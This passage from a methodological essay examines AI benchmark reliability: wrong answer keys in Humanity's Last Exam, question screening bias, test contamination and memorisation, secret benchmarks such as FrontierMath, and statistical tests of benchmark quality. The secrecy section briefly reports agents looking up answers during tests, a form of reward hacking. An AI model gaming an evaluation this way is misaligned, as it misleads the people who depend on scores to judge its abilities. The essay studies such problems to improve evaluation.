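The share of test questions with wrong answer keys rises as the screening model improves, because a better model fails fewer sound questions. If 5% of the candidate questions have wrong keys, screening with a model that solves half of the sound questions produces a test with 10% wrong keys. That share rises to 51% if the model solves 95% of the sound questions.

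The same reasoning gives a rough figure for Humanity's Last Exam. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed the screening, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 that passed, or 27%. This estimate is crude because one question could account for several attempts, but it shows that the error rate can be high even when question writers are careful.

It does require careful reviewers. In the example with 1,000 drafts, reviewers would have to catch 45 of the 50 wrong keys just to bring the error rate back to the original 5%. If they caught half, 21% of the test would still have a wrong key.

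In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the exam's chemistry and biology questions using expert review and AI analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading in light of published research. The Decoder reported that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

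The exam's organisers found an error rate of 18% in their own check and promised to keep revising the exam. The two figures may differ partly because people can disagree about what counts as "misleading". Even 18% is nearly three times the rate of faulty questions that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU.

### What changes when experts repair the exam?

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. Several frontier models also attempted each question eight times, so that reviewers could examine cases where the models disagreed with the key. Internal experts made the final decisions and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two outside teams independently proposed repairs to many of the others, and the internal experts chose or combined these proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions.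 The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because nobody with the right expertise could settle them.

One computer science question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The task is to give the share of tokens accepted when both models are the same. The original answer key put it below 100% because of tiny differences in how the hardware does the calculations. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, and the reviewers corrected the key. Under the original key, a model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong, and the screening favored questions that models got wrong.

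The table shows the results on text-only questions. The last two columns cover only those whose wording or answer the team changed.

| Model | Original exam | Repaired exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
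| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues don't count every revision as a scoring error, since some of the 1,143 revised questions only had a faulty explanation. Models' score gains give an estimate of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 10.0 points overall, so the changed questions must be about 26% of the text-only exam. The gains of four other models give the same figure. This estimate is close to FutureHouse's result, but it covers more subjects and includes some formatting faults that may not have misled anyone.

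The errors lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points but did not change the ranking on the whole exam. On the changed questions alone, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 5.6 points before the repair and trailed it by 2.3 points afterwards. With roughly 560 changed questions, the new gap is only about one standard error, so the repair removed Claude's misleading lead but did not establish that GPT-5.2 is better on these questions.

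Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used models to help find and repair faults in the exam. The new answer key could therefore favour models that reason like the ones they used. But Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, and four of the other six models gained more, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

Repairs also made the models look better calibrated. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Some answers that had looked like confident mistakes were correct.

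### From 8% to 80%

The organisers have published two revisions of their own. They keep correcting the first, HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. They intend it to succeed the original when models reach the original's noise ceiling. HLE-Diamond, released the same month, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In the Artificial Analysis setup, a model answers each question once without tools, and another model grades the answer.

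| Date | Version | Model | Score without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Original | o1 | 8.0% |
| April 2025 | Preview, text only | Leader of Scale AI's ranking | 18.6% |
| Later in 2025 | Original | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| February 2026 | Original, text only | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% |
| Autumn 2026 | Original | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% |
| October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |
| November 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% |

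The April 2025 score is from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). The setups differ, so the table shows the trend but not exact gains. For example, Anthropic reported the 60.9% itself, while the best score on the organisers' leaderboard for the original exam is 54.8%.

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, but progress was somewhat slower.

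Scores on the original HLE and on HLE-Diamond are not interchangeable. Repairing faulty questions should raise a score, as Zhai and colleagues found. Yet Fable 5.1 scored 60% on HLE-Diamond in Artificial Analysis' test, about the same as Anthropic had reported for the original. HLE-Diamond may contain harder questions, which would cancel the gain from better answer keys. Differences in grading or in how often Fable refused to answer could also explain the similar scores.

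HLE-Diamond separates Fable 5.2 from the other current leaders. Fable scores at least 8 points higher than both GPT-6.2 Astra (72.2%) and Gemini 4 Neon (71.3%). On 1,000 questions, that gap is about four standard errors, even without pairing the models' results question by question. Astra and Neon are too close to rank.

### Do rare failures matter to ordinary users?

Critics object that questions chosen because models fail them show nothing about typical use. They are right that such a test can't show how often models fail. A test maker who tried 1,000 questions for each failure and one who tried three can end up with tests that look equally hard, because the published score doesn't show how many questions were tried.

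Screening with existing models eliminated about 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam, or 81%. Suppose a newer model could solve all of those and half of the rest. It would score about 50% on the exam but solve about 91% of all the attempts. A model that also solved all the eliminated questions but scored 60% on the exam would solve about 93%, so a 10-point gap on the exam would be a gap of only 2 points across all the attempts. This estimate treats each attempt as a separate question and assumes that review didn't change the difficulty. The attempted questions were hardly typical, since contributors could win money by writing ones that the models failed.

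Defenders of adversarial tests reply that easy questions can't show which of two strong models is better. If both solve 95% of ordinary questions, nearly all the useful information is in the other 5%, so most items in a random sample are of little use. On HLE-Diamond, for example, Artificial Analysis found in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, while Opus led by 58% to 50% on the knowledge questions, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. All of Opus's 4-point lead on the whole test therefore came from knowledge. That lead matters to someone who needs a model to recall obscure facts from memory, and much less to someone whose model can search the web.

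This defence works only if the models being compared were not used to screen the questions. In the worked example, A and B differed on 30 of the 100 items, and screening with both removed all 30. The remaining failures show what both models lack, which helps developers decide what to work on but doesn't help a customer choose between them.

Finding failures can also be useful when the goal isn't to rank models. A hospital may want to know whether a model ever makes a certain dangerous mistake, and someone writing questions to provoke that mistake will find an example sooner than someone testing random cases. To learn how often the mistake occurs, the hospital would still need to test the model on a random sample of its own cases.

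### Fairer ways to screen

The simplest remedy is to rank only models that took no part in the screening. The *Nature* paper lists models released before and after the exam in separate groups, but it does so because developers of the later models could have seen the public questions. To compare the screening models with each other, a test maker needs some unfiltered questions.

Screening questions with models from several developers spreads the penalty but doesn't remove it. Test makers could measure the remaining bias by dividing the draft questions at random into three groups and screening each group with a different developer's model. If Claude models did worse on the questions a Claude model had screened, and GPT models did worse on those a GPT model had screened, the differences would show how large the bias is. This only works if the test maker publishes which model screened each question.

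Replacing easy questions with harder ones, as the organisers did for HLE-Rolling, keeps a test useful for longer. But if the failures of one current model decide which questions count as hard, the revised test is again biased, this time against that model. Dropping only the questions that every leading model solves, as with CritPt, is safer.

To catch wrong answer keys, experts should review every question that remains after the filtering, which in the example means checking 145 questions instead of 1,000. Ideally, a specialist would solve each one without seeing the key, since a plausible explanation can persuade a hurried reviewer. Questions on which several models confidently contradict the key are worth checking early, because Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and faults in the question or answer.

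However, the reviewers shouldn't simply adopt the models' answer. Models often make the same mistake, and changing the key to match them would mark that mistake as correct. The questions most worth keeping are those that all the models get confidently wrong, and an expert has to work through them to tell them apart from faulty questions.

Test makers could also keep a random sample of the draft questions, including ones that models solved, and report a separate score on it. A few hundred of these questions, with their answers checked in the same way, would show how a model does on what the experts first wrote. Comparing that score with the model's score on the questions that earlier models couldn't solve would show how much of the difficulty came from the selection.

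## Does keeping the questions secret help?

The public questions of Humanity's Last Exam come with their answers, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Test makers can prevent this by keeping the questions secret. Secrecy also stops an agent from looking up the answer during a test, a problem that Cursor's *Reward hacking coding benchmarks* describes for tasks taken from public code. But it can't stop developers from training models on similar questions, and it doesn't make an easy test harder.

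Suppose a model scores 90% on a public maths test, with 4 of those points coming from remembering particular answers and 6 from practice with this style of problem. It would score 80% on equally difficult problems in an unfamiliar style. On a secret test in the same style as the public one, it would score 86%, because secrecy removes the effect of memory but not of practice.

Practice on some benchmarks can greatly raise a model's scores on others. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a project that built French and English language models and deliberately trained one of them on the test sets of many benchmarks. It reports that this model's scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of that training, by up to 17 points on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions. Keeping CareQA secret would not have prevented that gain unless the training material contained close copies of its questions. The model may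 have learned some medicine or become better at answering exam questions.

### Who can read a secret question?

Most frontier models run only on their developers' servers, so testing one on secret questions means sending those questions to the developer. The developer could keep them and work out the answers later, even without the answer key. The questions stay fully secret from the developer only if the model runs somewhere the developer can't see.

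| Arrangement | Example | What the public can read | What the model's developer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | FrontierCode 2.0, 132 tasks | No tasks | The prompts, if the model runs on its servers |
| Public sample, hidden remainder | FrontierMath, 338 problems | 12 problems | The prompts; OpenAI also has many of the solutions |
| Answers withheld | A 50-problem part of FrontierMath | Nothing | OpenAI has the questions but not the solutions |
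| Semi-private | One set of ARC-AGI puzzles | Nothing | The prompts |
| Private and offline | Another set of ARC-AGI puzzles | Nothing | Nothing |
| Renewed | First Proof, batches of research problems | Each batch after its release | Each batch after its release |

A public sample shows outsiders what the questions are like. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes examples that are not in the live test. This keeps every live question secret, but sound examples are only weak evidence that the live questions are sound.

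Secret tests already strongly influence rankings. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index are private, and together they make up 60% of the total score. One of them, the physics test CritPt, uses an official grading server, so a tester can run it without having the answer key.

### GSM1k, a newly written twin

To find out how much models gain from having seen a test, researchers can write a new one that is as similar as possible and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems from 2021. The drop from the old test to the new one is

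*m* + *d*

where *m* is the gain from having seen the old items and *d* is how much harder the new ones are. The comparison measures *m* only if *d* is close to zero.

To build GSM1k, Scale AI had people write 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote others that needed the same number of steps. A second person then solved every problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded those on which the two disagreed. After a final quality check, it dropped more problems so that the remaining answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

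Several checks suggest that *d* is small. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both tests.

The largest drop was about 8 points. The standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points for a score near 80%, so chance can't explain that result, though it could explain a 2-point drop. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new problems. Frontier models of the time showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. These results are also good evidence that GSM1k isn't harder, since harder problems should have lowered the frontier models' scores too.

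Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Memorization of the questions is a natural explanation, but the relationship was loose, and training on similar problems could account for some of the drop.

Frontier developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems without remembering them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. Overfitted models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. Remembering the answers adds little on a test that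 models can already solve, so GSM1k's finding that frontier models showed little overfitting in 2024 doesn't extend to harder tests.

### What later twins found

MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), applies the same idea to programming. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the solutions and hidden tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two recent models under one harness.

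| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's own tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, so when the benchmark came out, models had no earlier fix to memorise. Newly written tasks offer this protection only until their owner publishes them.

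The drops are large, at about 2.0 and 2.5 standard errors even without pairing the tasks. But unlike GSM1k, the comparison has no older model or group of people to show that *d* is near zero. A task with an unusual extra requirement may be harder for any programmer, which would explain why the two models lost similar amounts. Kimi also stays ahead on the changed tasks, by 5.5 points instead of 8.0, so the result casts more doubt on the size of both scores than on which model is better.

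Stronger evidence comes from Terminal-Bench. Its tests are not private, but the model can't see them while it works. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When researchers started Kimi K3.1 Pro on a list of the task's instructions, the model included all four ranges that the tests check. It could have guessed conventional ranges, so this example is weaker than it looks. But Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who first reported such cases, also changed a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the hidden rule. In the repeat study, an automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's own work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

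### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examines four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model's output matched the whole question, its options and the reference answer.

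Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a science quiz) and 80.1% of GSM8K from memory, including a typo in one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and went from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The drop shows how much of a model's score came from items it had seen, but not how much seeing them raised the score, because the model could have solved many of them anyway.

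Comparing accuracy on recited items with accuracy on the rest gives a better estimate of how much memorisation raised the score. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2% overall and 17.2% when recited items counted as wrong, which means it solved 92.4% of the recited problems and 86.5% of the others. If it had solved all of them at the lower rate, its total would have fallen by about 5 points, rather than the 74 points lost under that scoring. On OpenBookQA, the two rates were 98.8% and 97.3%. The model may also have memorised problems it didn't recite, so these estimates could be too low. Testing it on newly written, matching problems would settle this.

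A high score on a public test can come from memory alone, and in extreme cases this can reverse a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) trained a tiny model, with half a billion parameters, to memorise 200 public science questions. The model outranked GPT-4o mini on those questions but lost its advantage on 100 new questions testing the same skill.

### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar and colleagues compared 56 public benchmarks with four private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation. They conclude that test makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

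The advice is reasonable, but four private benchmarks provide almost no evidence for it. Of all 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, so four picked at random would have a 6.5% chance of including no highly saturated ones. Even if none of the four private tests had been highly saturated, that count alone would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing average values of the saturation index is more sensitive, but the study could still reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations or more.

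Saturation is also the wrong outcome for judging whether secrecy works, because a private test should still saturate when models become good at the task. Secrecy should prevent only the saturation that comes from models memorising the questions. To check whether it does, researchers need to give the same models public and private questions of equal difficulty.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, comes closer to that design. It publishes one set, sends a semi-private set to companies' models, and reserves a third for competition programs that run without internet access. In December 2024 it reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles and 75.7% of 100 semi-private ones. With far more computing time, o3 solved 91.5% and 87.5%.

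Both gaps suggest some benefit from familiarity with the public puzzles, but they are only 1.5 and 1.1 standard errors. The foundation also hadn't carefully matched the difficulty of the first version's sets, as it did for the second version. The fully private set can't settle the question for models like o3, which run only on their developers' servers and so can't enter an offline competition.

### FrontierMath

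In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems written and checked by specialists. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. The model can write and run Python code, and it submits its answer as a short program so that a computer can grade it. At launch, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%.

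OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI agreed to withhold. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

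Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about these terms. Under the contract, Epoch AI couldn't disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and has acknowledged that it should have done so more consistently.

Epoch AI said in a statement posted under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath material. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from a secret test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores best or by buying training problems in the same areas. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician,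 says he believes OpenAI's result but can't vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld problems.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The earlier result could still have been honest, since the released model differed from the one in the announcement, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have allowed more computing time. But the gap shows why outsiders shouldn't treat a developer's score on a secret test as equivalent to an independent one.

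The 50 withheld problems are a weak safeguard. Suppose a model would solve half of all the problems without special access, and the test compares its score on those 50 with its score on the other 250. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/250)

or 7.7 points. Access would have to raise the model's score by about 22 points for the comparison to detect it reliably. Near 90%, the figure is about 13 points. OpenAI also has the text of the withheld problems, so mathematicians working for the company could in principle solve them.

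By 2026, OpenAI's access to FrontierMath had not guaranteed it first place. The June 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead, with 87% on the first three tiers of difficulty and 88% on the fourth. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives a best score of 94% by September. Much of this rise must be real, because Anthropic had no access to the solutions. FrontierMath has gone from almost impossible to almost solved in under two years, although nearly all of it is secret.

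### Errors that outsiders can't find

Part of the rise also came from corrections to the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Every model's score rose, so the early scores of 2% and 25% are not quite comparable with the later ones.

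The errors had lasted a year and a half in a test that specialists had written and reviewed. Outsiders could do little about them because they could read only a few problems. Humanity's Last Exam was public, so FutureHouse was able to find its errors within months. SWE-Bench Pro was also public, so OpenAI could audit it even though Scale AI had made it.

Publishing a test doesn't guarantee an early audit, however, because somebody still has to pay experts to check the questions. MMLU was public for four years before Gema and colleagues re-checked a large sample of it.

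Difficult tests most need their answers checked, because few people can tell a wrong answer key from a model's mistake. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers examined six physics tests. They found that most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong reflected faults in the tests or the grading. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Given four attempts at each of the 54 CritPt problems that the experts kept, it solved 94.4% of them at least once. These scores leave out questions that the experts couldn't repair, so the corrected tests are smaller and possibly easier. Still, a secret test with as many faults could make models seem worse at physics than they are for years.

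### How can people trust a test they can't read?

An owner can let an independent auditor read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. The auditor can check a random sample instead of the whole test. If 30 sampled questions contain no errors, the error rate of the whole test is probably below 10%, because a test with a 10% error rate would pass this check only 4% of the time. The same check on FrontierMath's original version would have found about 13 faulty problems. The auditor has to choose the sample, because an owner would offer the best questions.

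Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has started Benchmark Reviews, a project to assess the quality of benchmarks. The project is a good candidate for this role, except for tests that Epoch AI makes itself.

A cryptographic commitment addresses a narrower worry, that the owner might change the questions after seeing the results. Before the test, the owner adds a long random string to the file of questions and answers, runs the file through a hash function, and publishes the short code it produces. Changing even one character of the file would change the code, so when the owner later releases the file and the string, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nothing has changed. The random string stops people from guessing a short question and checking the guess against the code. With a separate code for each item, an auditor can choose items at random and have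 the owner reveal only those.

A commitment doesn't show that the answers are right or that no developer has seen them. A third party, such as a university or a government institute, could limit access by holding the questions, running every model under the same conditions, and giving developers only the scores. A model's developer could still read the prompts on its own servers, unless it agreed to delete them or supplied a copy of the model for the third party to run. Written guarantees of this kind would be better than FrontierMath's verbal agreement, but outsiders would have trouble verifying either.

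The simplest remedy is to set a deadline for publishing the questions. Anyone can then check the scores, and by that time the questions have usually lost most of their value. Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. It also kept back some problems it had never sent to any company, in case the main set leaked through testing.

### Tests that keep changing

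Some test makers replace the questions before models can learn them. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent competitions, papers and news. A new question's date protects it without secrecy, but only when testing models whose training ended before the question appeared. Once a question is public, outsiders can check its answer.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) applies this idea to newly published text. If a model gives a token probability *p*, storing that token takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits. A model that predicts new text well can therefore compress it into fewer bits. The method needs no answer key, and fresh text is plentiful. But it is for comparing base models, and good prediction is only indirect evidence of how useful a finished assistant will be.

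New questions written by experts are much scarcer. First Proof publishes research-level mathematics problems in batches, and the second batch had ten. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven. With seven solved, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. If the next batch gives a different score, the models may have changed or the problems may be easier or harder. Test makers can separate these effects by giving some older models both batches, provided those models haven't seen either one.

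Answers to unsolved problems can't leak into the training data, because nobody has them yet. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 unsolved conjectures and published the list. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the test doesn't need an answer key that might contain errors. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none. The result is hard to dispute but separates the models very little. Once someone publishes a solution, it can enter the training data, and the problem is no longer a clean test.

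### A private test of one's own

A company or an individual can also keep a few tasks from their own work as a private test. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code licensed from real companies, so models can't have seen the solutions on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the standard error would be about 15 points, even with eight attempts at each task.

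A test run by one person is usually even smaller. In *Kimi K3 Is Already Close to Claude on a Real Coding Task*, Schmalbach (2026) gave the same programming task to Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all three passed the external check. The result is useful to someone whose typical work resembles the task, since a cheaper model may be good enough, but it doesn't show that the three models are equally capable.

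A personal test will rarely rank two frontier models, because on 20 tasks one model must lead by at least 30 points, with six wins and no losses, to pass the usual significance test. Such a test is better at finding a model that fails at something the user needs, particularly if the user runs each task several times and grades the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Anyone who runs the test through an ordinary chat product should first check whether the provider may train on the conversations.

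## How can one tell whether a new test is better than an old one?

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with 53 points each. On version 5, which came out on 27 October, Astra scores 57 and Fable 49, according to Google DeepMind's table of results. The models are now 8 points apart because version 5 contains different tests.

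Six criteria help to judge whether such a change is an improvement:

| Criterion | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Room above the best score | Count the sound items that the best model still misses | Wrong answer keys look like room |
| Separation beyond chance | Compare the spread of the top models' scores with the standard error | Luck spreads scores more on small tests |
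| Repeatability | Compare two halves of the test, two runs and two harnesses | Very unequal models make any ranking look stable |
| Low error rate | Have experts check a random sample of items | Checking only the items that models fail |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | Compare scores with results from real work | Treating another benchmark as an outside outcome |
| Cost | Work out the money and hours needed to detect a given gap | A low price per item, if the test needs many more items |

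Agreement with older tests is missing from the table because it can count for or against a new test.

### Room above the best score

At launch, the best percentage scores on version 5 ranged from 33% on GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents, to 78% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software. Such percentages can exaggerate how much room is left for improvement.

For example, Artificial Analysis removed 30 problems from the physics test CritPt that seven frontier models always solved. If GPT-6 Astra solves them too, removing them widens the gap between its score and a perfect score from 16 points to 28, although Astra misses the equivalent of about 11 problems either way. Removing them also hides the failures of any later model that can't solve them.

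Wrong answer keys can also make a test seem to leave more room for improvement than it does. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how many strong models report them. Humanity's Last Exam ranks first, although its organisers found errors in 18% of it. The ranking doesn't account for errors, so a question with a wrong key counts as room for improvement because good models keep missing it. If models can't get credit for correct answers to 18% of the questions, a model that scores 61% has about 21 points of room left instead of 39.

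### Separation beyond chance

Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 42% each. With 132 tasks, the standard error of this 4-point gap is about 6 points without pairing and 4 points under Wang's rule for paired comparisons. Two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points between a third and a half of the time. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 2,400 tasks without pairing and 1,200 with it.

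A similar calculation works for a whole test. Scores differ partly because the models differ and partly through luck. If *D* is the standard deviation of the top models' scores and *E* is the typical standard error of one score, the share of the variance that reflects real differences is roughly

1 − *E*²/*D*²

Wang's rule halves *E*² because the models answer the same items, so some of the luck in their scores cancels out. The table applies both the full and halved versions to five frontier models for which Google DeepMind lists scores on two of the index's tests.

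| Test | Tasks | Range of scores | *D* | *E* | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 43.3% to 64.8% | 8.8 points | 5.8 points | 56% to 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 52.0% to 65.2% | 4.8 points | 6.0 points | 0% to 19% |

The tests are almost the same size, but only the first clearly separates these models. Five models are too few to estimate the shares precisely. Artificial Analysis runs each test three times, which reduces the error somewhat.

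An index can give more weight to tests that still separate the best models, as *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) does for 452 public benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the spread among its ten best recent models, the share of recent models that have a score on it, and how new those models are. Saturated tests automatically lose weight because their top scores are close together. A test that separates models well also gets little weight if few new models have taken it. For example, values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 give a weight of 0.054.

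The versions of the formula Hudson tried ranked the models in a similar order overall, with rank correlations above 0.90, but differed more near the top. When spread was the only factor, the two best models for managing computer systems swapped places, and the eighth fell four places.

Raw spread also favours small tests. If several equally good models each solve about half the items, luck alone can give their scores a standard deviation of 8 points on a 40-item test and 1.6 on a 1,000-item test. Subtracting *E*² from *D*² before setting the weights would correct for this.

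### Repeatability

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) checks whether its new test gives consistent results. The researchers ranked 25 entries on the public tasks and again on held-out tasks, and about 93% of pairs of entries kept their order (Kendall's tau of 0.87). Only 79% of individual results were the same in all three runs, but averaging over the runs removed most of that noise. Two halves of the test agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.98.

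A test can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 31,000 attempts at agentic tasks, defining reliability as the share of variance that reflects the differences one wants to measure. On nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of a model together with its harness. For rankings of the models themselves, it was between 0.15 and 0.84.

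In simplified notation, the reliability of a model ranking is

*M*/(*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *e*/(*th*))

Here *M* is the variance between models, *T* reflects how differently models respond to particular tasks, *H* reflects how differently they respond to particular harnesses, and *e* is the remaining noise. The test uses *t* tasks and *h* harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except *H*/*h*. If *H* is as large as *M* and the test uses two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

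Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode and CritPt in its own harness, Stirrup. It uses the same harness for every model, but a company that uses a different one may see a different ranking.

Adding more benchmarks improves reliability more than adding more tasks from the same one. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Using only 14 tasks from each benchmark would still give a reliability of about 0.71, and would cost about $8,100 instead of more than $47,000. This is a good reason to combine several tests, provided the added ones are about as informative as the first.

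### When a new test disagrees with the old ones

A new test that ranks models in exactly the same order as older tests adds little, unless it is cheaper to run or leaves more room for scores to rise. If the order differs, the new test may measure something the older ones don't, or its scores may just be noisy.

*Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement between benchmarks as a sign of quality, and scores each benchmark partly by its average Kendall's tau with others in its field. AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, has the lowest agreement of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.52, yet it gets the highest overall quality score because it does well on the paper's other measures. Its agreement may be low because it tests a somewhat different skill, or because it has so few problems that its ranking is noisy.

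To tell these apart, one first needs to know how much agreement is possible. If two tests have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, the correlation between their scores is approximately

true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

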